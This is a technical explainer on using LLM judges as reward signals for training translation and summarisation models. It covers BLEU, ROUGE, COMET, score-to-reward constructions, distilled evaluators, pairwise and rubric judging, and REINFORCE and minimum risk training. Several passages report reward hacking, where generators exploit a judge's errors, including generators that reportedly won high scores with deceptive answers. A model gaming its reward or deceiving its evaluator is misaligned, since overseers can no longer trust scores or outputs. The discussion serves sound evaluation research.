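# LLM judges as reward signals for text generation, and whether the gains hold under other measures

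## Background: generated text, overlap metrics, learned metrics and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, usually ones written by another model. Researchers first used LLM judges to evaluate text generators. They now also use the judge's score as a reward, the number that training is meant to raise, so that a translation or summarisation model learns to produce text the judge rates highly. A model trained this way usually scores better with that judge, but its translations may not be more accurate or its summaries more faithful. Researchers check this with other measures: counts of words shared with a human-written text, smaller neural models trained to predict human ratings, other LLM judges, and human raters. These measures often disagree because each produces its scores in a different way.

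### How a model generates text

Translation and summarisation are forms of sequence generation. A model takes an input *x*, say a German sentence, and produces an output *y* one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already produced. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats until the text ends. The probability of the whole output is therefore a product, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, write as

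$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *N* for the number of tokens and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the tokens before position *t*. A sentence of nine tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.39. Because the model defines a probability distribution over outputs, researchers who train it by reinforcement learning call it a policy.

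Standard training uses inputs paired with references, which are human-written or otherwise trusted outputs. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts θ to make the references as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log *P*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub>, *x*) over their tokens. This teaches the model to predict the next token of the reference, but not that one translation is better than another. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the reference token, so it is the same whether the remaining probability went to a good synonym or to a blunder.

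*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of scoring methods, describes a further mismatch. During training, the model always receives the correct preceding tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, including mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Training directly on a score for whole outputs would address both problems, provided a good score is available.

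### Overlap metrics

The oldest automatic scores still in wide use compare the output with a reference word by word. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002, counts n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it computes the precision *p*<sub>n</sub>, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. For example, if the output is "the" repeated eight times and the reference contains "the" once, the one-word precision is 1/8, whereas without clipping it would be 1.

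Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. With output length *c* and reference length *r*,

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin proposed for summarisation in 2004, was originally based on recall instead of precision. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Many papers now report a version that combines recall with precision.

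Such counting can go wrong. Suppose the reference translation of a drug label is "the patient should not take this medicine with alcohol". One system outputs "the patient should take this medicine with alcohol", and another outputs "patients should avoid alcohol while taking this drug".

| | Near-copy, meaning reversed | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Matching 2-grams | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
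| Matching 3-grams | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching 4-grams | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 61 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The dangerous translation scores 61 BLEU points and the safe paraphrase scores 0. Common BLEU software replaces the zero counts with small fractions, which would raise the paraphrase's score to about 6. A variant called chrF compares runs of characters, so "patient" and "patients" partly match, but "avoid" still gets almost no credit against "should not take". Wang and colleagues make the same criticism with a less serious example, "utilize" and "use".

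Overlap metrics are still useful. They take little compute, anyone can reproduce them, and they compare the output with a text that a person has approved. They penalize an output that is in the wrong language or leaves out half the source. Over thousands of sentences, some of the effects of chance differences in wording also cancel out.

### Learned metrics and LLM judges

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the rating that a person would give an output. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's score and the human rating. The best-known family is COMET. Its 2022 version builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and computes a score from numerical representations of the source, the translation and the reference. Its training ratings came largely from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect human judgements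 of competing systems. BLEURT compares the output with the reference and does not use the source. xCOMET gives a score and marks the passages that contain errors. Google's MetricX has grown along with language models, and its 2025 version starts from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and is trained on ratings from WMT 2015 to 2023.

These metrics can give credit for a synonym or a reworded sentence because the underlying language model represents words of similar meaning in similar ways. They are weaker on cases the human ratings did not cover. At WMT25, research teams built test cases to expose faults in automatic scorers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scorers were prone to accept fluent text with irrelevant content, showed gender bias, and agreed poorly with people on languages with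 little training data.

An LLM judge works from a prompt and needs no collection of ratings. The user states the task, the criteria and the scale, and the model returns a score or a preference. The WMT25 organisers sent a single prompt template, without worked examples, to twelve general-purpose models. Other judges follow a more elaborate procedure. TransRubric, which the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) built in *Hy-MT3*, lists each problem in a translation with its type and severity before it gives a score from 0 to 100. A judge of this kind can in principle catch the missing "not" and explain the deduction. The user can change the criterion by editing the prompt, without another round of training. However, the judge is limited by the model's command of the languages concerned, as the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) acknowledges for its own LLM judges.

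Learned metrics and LLM judges can be reference-based or reference-free. Reference-based scoring compares the output with a reference, while reference-free scoring, also called quality estimation, uses only the input and the output. A reference-free scorer can provide training rewards for inputs that nobody has translated or summarised, but its scores depend entirely on how well the scorer interprets the source. A reference helps to clarify what the source means, though it can bias the score towards one wording, and any mistake in it becomes part of the standard for judging the output.

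### How researchers measure agreement with people

Researchers usually test a scorer by checking whether it agrees with human ratings. WMT25 used two rating procedures. In error span annotation (ESA), annotators mark the errors and then rate the translation on a scale from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". In multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), they label each error by category and severity, and a formula adds up the penalties, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7.

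Two rank correlations are the traditional way to compare a scorer with such ratings. Both ignore the size of the scores and look only at the order. Spearman's ρ compares the rank of each item in the two lists. With *n* items, no ties, and *d* the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rate four translations 90, 75, 60 and 20, and a metric scores them 0.80, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.40. The metric swaps the top two, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both coefficients are 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

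A metric's agreement with human judgments depends on whether researchers rank systems or single passages. System-level evaluation ranks whole translation systems by their average scores over many texts. Segment-level evaluation ranks single passages, so errors in individual scores don't average out. A reward has to work on single outputs, so segment-level agreement is closer to what training needs. System-level agreement is more relevant to the claim that a trained system beats its untrained version, because that claim rests on averages.

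Correlation also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations from the Greek physician Galen, the embedding-based metric BERTScore reached a correlation of 0.85 with expert scores on a text where quality varied widely. On another text, where nearly all the translations were good, no automatic metric correlated significantly with expert scores. The same problem will often arise with generators good enough to be worth training further, because nearly all their outputs will be good.

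Human ratings are noisy. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. Scores from ten runs of the judge, TransRubric, varied by only 3.3 points. This consistency favours the judge, though a judge can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. TransRubric matched the expert-revised standard on which of two translations was better in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator.

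### Where LLM judges stand now

The table below compares results from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and cover fourteen language pairs. The 2026 figures cover eight and come from *Hy-MT3*, which repeats them from the official WMT26 findings. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, shows whether the scorer's scores and human ratings lead to the same conclusion about two systems, with similar statistical confidence in that conclusion.

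| Scorer | Kind | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | – | – | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| BLEU | overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
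| chrF | overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |

In 2025 GPT-4.1 was the best scorer for ranking systems but worse than BLEU for ranking translations of the same passage (the segment level). Its segment-level score was slightly below the 0.494 of a control metric that receives only the translation, without the source or a reference. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple metrics surprising and do not claim to have explained it. They list possible reasons, including source texts chosen for difficulty, longer but fewer segments, and a wider range of languages. References helped at the segment level, where a scorer built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model reached 0.499 without them and 0.549 with them.

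By 2026 the strongest judges led at both levels, without references. It is hard to say how much the judges themselves improved, because both the segment measure and the references changed. The 2025 measure counts how often a scorer orders two translations correctly, ties included, whereas the 2026 measure correlates the sizes of the differences. Most of the 2025 references were fresh professional translations, but WMT (2026) announced that its references would come from corrected machine output or synthetic generation. Not every judge led. In the table in *Hy-MT3*, the judge built on Llama 3.3 trails chrF at both levels, although the paper claims that all LLM-based evaluators clearly beat the conventional metrics.

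Smaller trained metrics can also compete with general LLMs on specialised tasks. Gehrmann tested whether COMETKiwi, a reference-free metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, could pick which of two translations people had rated higher. On the harder English-to-Chinese cases, it chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it chose correctly 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. In a second experiment, on whether a summary's content is attributable to the source article, general LLMs including GPT-5 did worse than a dedicated model trained on ratings of the same kind.

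Agreement between LLM judges and people also depends on the criterion. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, includes a study in which lawyers and the model DeepSeek-V3 rated legal headnotes, the short summaries printed above a court decision. The Spearman correlation between their ratings was 0.26 overall. It was 0.27 to 0.30 for criteria that can be checked, such as the articles of law cited, and 0.07 for clarity and coherence.

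No single score can establish whether training has improved a generator. A fall in BLEU may mean that the model has learned to paraphrase, or that it has started to drop words like "not". A rise in COMET is weaker evidence of improvement if COMET and the judge make the same mistakes. The *Preliminary Ranking* also warns that developers had already optimised some of the competing systems for the metrics that ranked them. The judge's score may have risen because the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. We therefore need to decide what must happen to the other measures before we can say that a rise in the judge's score means the text improved.

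## How an LLM's judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output that the generator samples. An LLM judge writes text, so developers must choose how to convert its verdict into a number. They can ask the judge for a score, train a small model to imitate the judge's scores, have the judge compare outputs in pairs, or have it check each output against a list of criteria. The choice affects how much compute training takes and how well the reward separates outputs of similar quality. Most current methods sample several outputs for the same input and make the better ones more probable, so the generator learns nothing from the samples if they all receive the same reward.

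### Asking the judge for a score

The simplest reward is the score that a prompted judge outputs, often a whole number. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade a model's answers to user instructions from 0 to 9.

Whole numbers produce many ties, but the judge has more information than it writes down. Before it writes the score, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including each possible score. Ordinary decoding keeps the most probable score and discards the others. The expected score uses all of them:

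$$s=\sum_x x\,p(x)$$

Here *x* is a possible score and *p*(*x*) is the judge's probability for it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 for one translation, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another. Both get a 7 under ordinary decoding, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. The formula became well known through G-Eval, an evaluation method from 2023. *SAGEval* (2024), a system for evaluating generated surveys and quizzes, uses it to reduce ties and skewed scores, and Liu and colleagues use it as their reward.

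In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's most probable score with its expected score. They tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with labels for the better answer. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, with a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the expected score still picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. A 99-point scale did not eliminate the ties, which still occurred in 20% and 24% of pairs.

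The expected score is less useful if the judge first writes a brief explanation, because the judge then tends to put most of its probability on one score. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the expected score from 72.7% to 79.3%. Judges trained to reason at length behave differently in training, as a later section explains.

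The method also requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of opinion summaries, estimates them by sampling about 100 replies and taking the mean. That may be practical for a test set, but a training reward would require about 100 times as many replies from the judge.

### Gates and length penalties

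If a judge combines several qualities into one score, a text can make up for a serious fault with strengths elsewhere. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Translate-R1* by using gates in the summarisation reward, which are conditions an output must meet to receive any reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to call a translation tool, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model judged its summaries and translations.

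A program checks each summary before the judge sees it. If more than half of the sentences are copied from the article, the reward is 0 and no judge call is necessary. Otherwise the judge decides whether the summary has the same main topic as the reference, whether it is free of invented facts, and whether it actually condenses the article. Failing any of these makes the reward 0. If the summary passes them all, the judge awards a score *c* from 0 to 4 for its coverage of key details. With *r* for the summary's length divided by the reference's length, the reward is

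$$R=\frac{c}{4}\,m,\qquad m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\le 2\\ e^{-0.5(r-2)} & \text{if } r>2\end{cases}$$

For example, if the reference has 20 words, a 60-word summary that passes every gate and scores 3 for details has a length ratio of 3. Its *m* is therefore about 0.61, and its reward is 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.45. The same coverage in 40 words would get 0.75. Complete coverage in 60 words would get only 0.61, so using 20 extra words to add one more detail would lower the reward.

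The translation reward in *Translate-R1* has no gates. The judge awards 0 to 2 points for accuracy and 0 to 2 for completeness, and the reward is the total divided by 4. The drug label that loses its "not" could receive 0 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, and still earn half the maximum reward. The reward can take only five values, so some of the eight outputs that Jayarao and colleagues sample per prompt must tie. They do use a gate for writing tasks. If the task requires a language other than English, a text in English earns 0 however well it follows the other instructions.

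With a gate, a single wrong verdict can reduce a good output's reward to zero. A gate also gives no partial credit to outputs that nearly pass, which is a problem when the generator is still weak. Before training, summaries in languages with little training data received on average 2.5% of the maximum reward, so in many groups of samples every reward was probably zero. Jayarao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores vary more than the exact-match rewards they use for mathematics, and they partly attribute noisier results on summarisation and translation to this. Their judge is also the same model as the translation tool, so it grades its own output whenever the generator passes on a translation from the tool.

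### Distilling the judge into a small evaluator

Training can require hundreds of thousands of judgements, and a large judge is slow. Distillation reduces this delay by training a small model to reproduce the large judge's scores and supply the reward in its place. Wang and colleagues first posted a three-stage method of this kind in 2023 as "evaluation capability transfer" and later renamed it the Customized Sequence Evaluation Metric, or CSEM.

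They first collect texts of varying quality. They train a generator by maximum likelihood and choose 15,000 inputs from its training set. For each input, they sample five outputs from different checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved during training. They add the reference and pick one of the six texts at random. They sample the outputs with top-*k* sampling, which draws each token from the *k* most probable candidates. Evaluators trained on these outputs agreed better with ChatGPT than evaluators trained on outputs from three other decoding methods, probably because the top-*k* outputs were more varied.

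ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) then rates each text from one to five stars. The prompt names a single criterion, such as fluency, or several, such as meaning and grammar. It can include the reference text or omit it, so the same procedure can produce both reference-based and reference-free evaluators. A scale from 0 to 100 led to lower correlations with human ratings than stars did. Adding labels from a second model, text-davinci-003, lowered the average correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.442 to 0.397, perhaps because the two models used the scale differently.

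In the last stage, Wang and colleagues rescale ChatGPT's star ratings to between 0 and 1 and train the evaluator to predict them. A RoBERTa text encoder with 125 million or 355 million parameters (XLM-RoBERTa for translation) turns the source, the output and the reference into one vector each. As in COMET, the evaluator multiplies and subtracts these vectors to compare the output with the other two texts, and a small network converts the result into a single score. Training minimises the squared error between this score and ChatGPT's rating, whereas other learned metrics use human ratings.

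Because the evaluator is trained by regression, it can return values between two star ratings. If ChatGPT gives three stars to half of a set of similar texts and four to the rest, the evaluator's error is smallest when it predicts three and a half. Wang and colleagues also tried classification, with each number of stars as a separate class. For the coherence of summaries, the 355M evaluator's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.529 with regression and 0.499 with classification.

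The main test used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The table gives the Spearman correlation with those ratings, averaged over the four criteria.

| Scorer | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| CSEM, 355M | 0.442 | 0.389 |
| CSEM, 125M | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| ChatGPT | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries | 0.385 | – |
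| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | – |

With references, both small evaluators agree with people better than ChatGPT, which labelled their training data, does. Wang and colleagues suggest that continuous scores and the COMET architecture account for this. Regression can also average out random variation in ChatGPT's ratings, but the evaluator will learn any error that ChatGPT makes consistently. Without references, ChatGPT still agrees with people better. This limits the result's value for training on inputs that have no reference, where a small evaluator would be most useful as a reward. The test also suited CSEM, whose training inputs come from the same news collection as SummEval's articles.

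An evaluator has more difficulty outperforming its teacher when the teacher is a stronger model. When GPT-4 supplied the labels, the 355M evaluator scored higher than GPT-4 on coherence (0.584 against 0.571) but lower on relevance (0.540 against 0.563). Human labels also worked better than the same number of ChatGPT labels. LLM labels have the advantage of being cheap to collect, but adding more brings diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues tried up to 25,000 and settled on 15,000.

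They also compared ratings with rankings. To train on rankings, they had ChatGPT choose the better of two outputs, *a* and *b*, and minimised −log σ(*M*(*a*) − *M*(*b*)), where *M* is the evaluator's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. This is the usual way to train a reward model on human preferences. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same input, so the evaluator could score every summary of one article about 10 and every summary of another about −1 without penalty. The evaluator trained on ratings correlated better with human judgements on SummEval and gave better results in reinforcement learning. The one trained on rankings did well at reranking, which needs only the order of outputs for one input. Adding a constant to all the scores for an input also doesn't affect training methods that compare samples for that input, so such offsets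 can't fully explain why ratings did better in reinforcement learning. The sizes of the gaps between scores may matter too.

Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT took at least 5 seconds to judge a query of about 100 words, while the distilled evaluators took at most 0.2 seconds. Their smaller translation dataset has 160,239 training pairs, and they sampled five outputs per input, so one pass requires about 800,000 judgements. At those speeds, judging the outputs one after another would take ChatGPT 46 days and the small evaluator less than two. Parallel calls would shorten both times, and current models and hardware are faster. Distillation would still require far fewer calls to the large model, which would label 15,000 texts once instead of judging 800,000 outputs on every pass.

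### Comparing outputs in pairs

A pairwise judge receives the input and two outputs and chooses the better one. Because a choice isn't yet a score for either output, Liu and colleagues compare all the outputs sampled for an input with one another and use each output's win rate as its reward. For a group of *G* outputs,

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\left[J(y_i,y_j)=y_i\right]$$

where *J* is the output that the judge prefers and the bracket counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If *A* beats *B*, *C* and *D*, *B* beats *C* and *D*, and *C* beats *D*, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If instead *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C*, *C* beats *A*, and all three beat *D*, then *A*, *B* and *C* each receive 0.67.

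Since every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the outputs are all excellent or all poor. The average therefore can't be used to track progress, and Liu and colleagues instead compared the trained model's answers with fixed ones from GPT-4o.

Direct comparison helps by forcing the judge to choose between close candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied in 3.9%. Direct comparison also captured 61.2% of the quality gain that perfect choices would give over random ones, a share that Landesberg calls recovery, while separate scores captured 21.1%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately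 unhelpful answer, which inflates both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing all pairs did worse than separate scores, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

Comparisons also seem to require a capable judge. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o did better when it chose between two answers than when it scored them separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, reached 81.6% on MT-Bench when scoring answers separately without an explanation. When choosing between two answers, it reached 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without. Judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To reduce this bias, Wang, Zhang and Choi present every pair in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of calls.

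A group of *G* outputs has *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that scored outputs singly, which is why they ran no larger experiments. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a method that avoids this quadratic growth by having the judge compare each summary with five synthetic examples of known quality. The judge answers "Better", "Worse" or "Similar", and the probabilities of these answers are weighted by the examples' grades to give one score. The method was designed for evaluation, but it would have another advantage as a reward, because the examples stay the same while the generator changes. GRRM, a later translation system, judges a group of samples together, relative to one another.

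### Marking a list of criteria

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. The judge receives the input, the output and the list, marks each item, and a formula combines the marks. If *c*<sub>k</sub> is the mark for criterion *k*, from 0 to 1, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is its weight, a simple reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the drug label might give three points for keeping the prohibition, one for mentioning the medicine and one for mentioning alcohol. The near-copy without "not" would get two of the five points, for a reward of 0.4, and the correct paraphrase would get all five, for a reward of 1. If the rubric gave no points unless the prohibition was kept, the near-copy's reward would be 0.

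Some rubrics apply to every input. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) includes one for evaluating answers with GPT-4o, which adds a point if an answer is relevant, another if it addresses a substantial part of the question, and a third if it answers the basic elements usefully. Other rubrics are specific to one input. Liu and colleagues had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, write criteria for each user instruction and passed them to a smaller judge, Qwen3-14B. The rubrics raised agreement between the two models' scores from 41.7 to 60.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. After the small judge was trained on the large one's scores, the rubrics raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7.

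A rubric makes it easier to see why an output earned its reward, but qualities missing from the rubric don't affect the reward. A translation could meet every item in the drug-label rubric and still add a false instruction about the dose. A rubric written by an LLM can also contain mistakes, which affect the reward of every output sampled for that input.

### What judging costs during training

The table shows how many LLM calls each construction needs to reward the samples for one input.

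| Construction | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled evaluator | 0 | 0 |
| One score per output | 8 | 16 |
| Rubric written for the input, then one call per output | 9 | 17 |
| Comparison with five graded examples | 40 | 80 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Expected score estimated from 100 replies | 800 | 1,600 |

These figures exclude work done before training, such as producing CSEM's 15,000 labels or writing the graded examples. With five examples, a group must have more than eleven samples before the fixed comparisons require fewer calls than judging each pair once.

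Judge calls also differ in length. Liu and colleagues trained judges with 8 billion parameters to reason before scoring, and the reasoning averaged 43 tokens at low effort and 982 at high effort. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.9 to 89.3. By default they ran such judges on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, as many as they used to train the generator. A full run took about 120 hours, or about 3,800 processor-hours for the judge alone. *Translate-R1* samples 6,144 outputs per training step, but its mathematics and multiple-choice answers need no judge, and automatic checks remove the need for some calls on the summaries.

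### Why agreement on a test set can mislead

Developers usually choose a judge by its correlation with reference ratings on a fixed set of outputs. This correlation depends both on how well the judge identifies which inputs tend to get good outputs and on how well it identifies the best output for a given input. Training that compares samples for the same input relies on the second ability.

Suppose people rate four translations of an easy sentence 90, 88, 86 and 84, and four translations of a hard one 50, 48, 46 and 44. A judge scores the same translations, in the same order, 84, 86, 88 and 90, and 44, 46, 48 and 50. It reverses the ranking for each sentence, so the worst translation would get the highest reward. Yet the Pearson correlation over all eight translations is 0.98, because the judge, like the human raters, scores the easy sentence's translations much higher than the hard one's.

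Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from similar models, and GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs for the same prompt. It chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%. The reference scores only approximate quality.

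Including a deliberately bad answer for each prompt in the test set raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. Recalibrating the judges' scores with a function that never reverses their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. In a pilot with 24 prompts and all four answers from the same generator, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot is too small for a firm estimate, but of these tests it most closely resembles training.

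CSEM's SummEval results avoid part of this problem because they are sample-level correlations, which are usually calculated across summaries of the same article and then averaged over articles. But the summaries came from different systems and varied more in quality than samples from a single generator normally would.

Landesberg tested the selection of finished answers and did no training. Liu and colleagues did both, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, whose verdicts count as the truth in an experiment. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, used those judges to train generators, and had the gold judge score the results. Qwen3-14B with rubrics had an agreement of 89.7 with the gold judge, but the generators trained with it received high rewards from their own judge and poor scores from the gold judge. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had a lower agreement of 85.9, yet its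 generators scored highly with both. Another reasoning judge, with 8 billion parameters and an agreement of 86.0, was trained without the gold judge's reasoning, and its generators failed in the same way as those trained with rubrics. Even the successful generators got their high scores by giving deceptive answers, which a later section examines.

A fixed test set can't reveal a judge's errors on kinds of answers that the set doesn't contain. Even errors it does contain can be easy to miss. Suppose a judge gives the highest score to a kind of bad answer that makes up one in a thousand test outputs. This hardly affects the judge's measured agreement. But once a generator produces such an answer during training, the high reward makes similar answers more probable, and they can grow from one in a thousand outputs to nearly all of them.

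## How a generator is optimised against the score

Once the judge has scored an output, training has to turn that number into a change in the generator's parameters θ. The aim is to make the average reward *r* as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

*D* is the set of training inputs, and the average covers every output the policy could produce, weighted by its probability. Maximum-likelihood training can calculate exactly how a small change in θ affects its loss. The effect on a reward is harder to calculate, because θ affects the reward only through the tokens the policy samples, and a star rating doesn't change smoothly when one word replaces another. Reinforcement learning therefore estimates the effect of θ from sampled outputs and their scores, and can treat the judge as a black box.

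### REINFORCE

The oldest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a change in θ raises a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is an average over outputs, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. Each update makes a sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. As a loss to minimise, Wang and colleagues write it as the average of −*r* log *P*.

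If the judge awards one to five stars, every reward is positive, and the update raises the probability of even the worst sample. Better samples get a larger increase, so the method works on average, but with only a few samples the gradient estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for outputs that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a simple baseline called leave-one-out, which is the average reward of the other samples for the same input. If four translations receive 4, 3, 3 and 2, the baseline for the first is 8/3 and its advantage is 1.33.

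### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from older translation systems to neural ones. They sample a set *S* of translations for each source sentence and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set. Minimum risk training (MRT) then minimises the expected loss over the set, which is the same as maximising the expected reward:

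$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}=-\sum_{y\in S}\tilde P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),\qquad \tilde P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}P_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Shen and colleagues illustrate the loss with three translations that have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50. Shifting probability toward the best translation, to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, raises the expected reward to 0.83.

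The exponent α controls how evenly probability is spread across the set. The probabilities of whole sentences differ enormously. If one translation has a probability of one in a million and another one in a hundred million, the first gets 99% of the rescaled probability when α is 1, but only 61% when α is 0.1. A small α therefore gives less probable translations more influence on the update.

Rescaling also provides a baseline. The gradient of the expected reward is

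$$\alpha\sum_{y\in S}\tilde P_\theta(y\mid x)\left(r(x,y)-\bar r\right)\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with $\bar r$ the weighted average reward of the set. An output gains probability only if it beats that average. This may help to explain why MRT did better than REINFORCE in the earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite when they choose it.

Shen and colleagues used smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the reward and found that 100 samples were enough. They always added the reference to the set, so the model had at least one good translation to move towards. Wang and colleagues used only five samples, with their distilled evaluator as the reward, and combined the reward loss with the ordinary likelihood loss:

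$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}},\qquad \lambda=0.7$$

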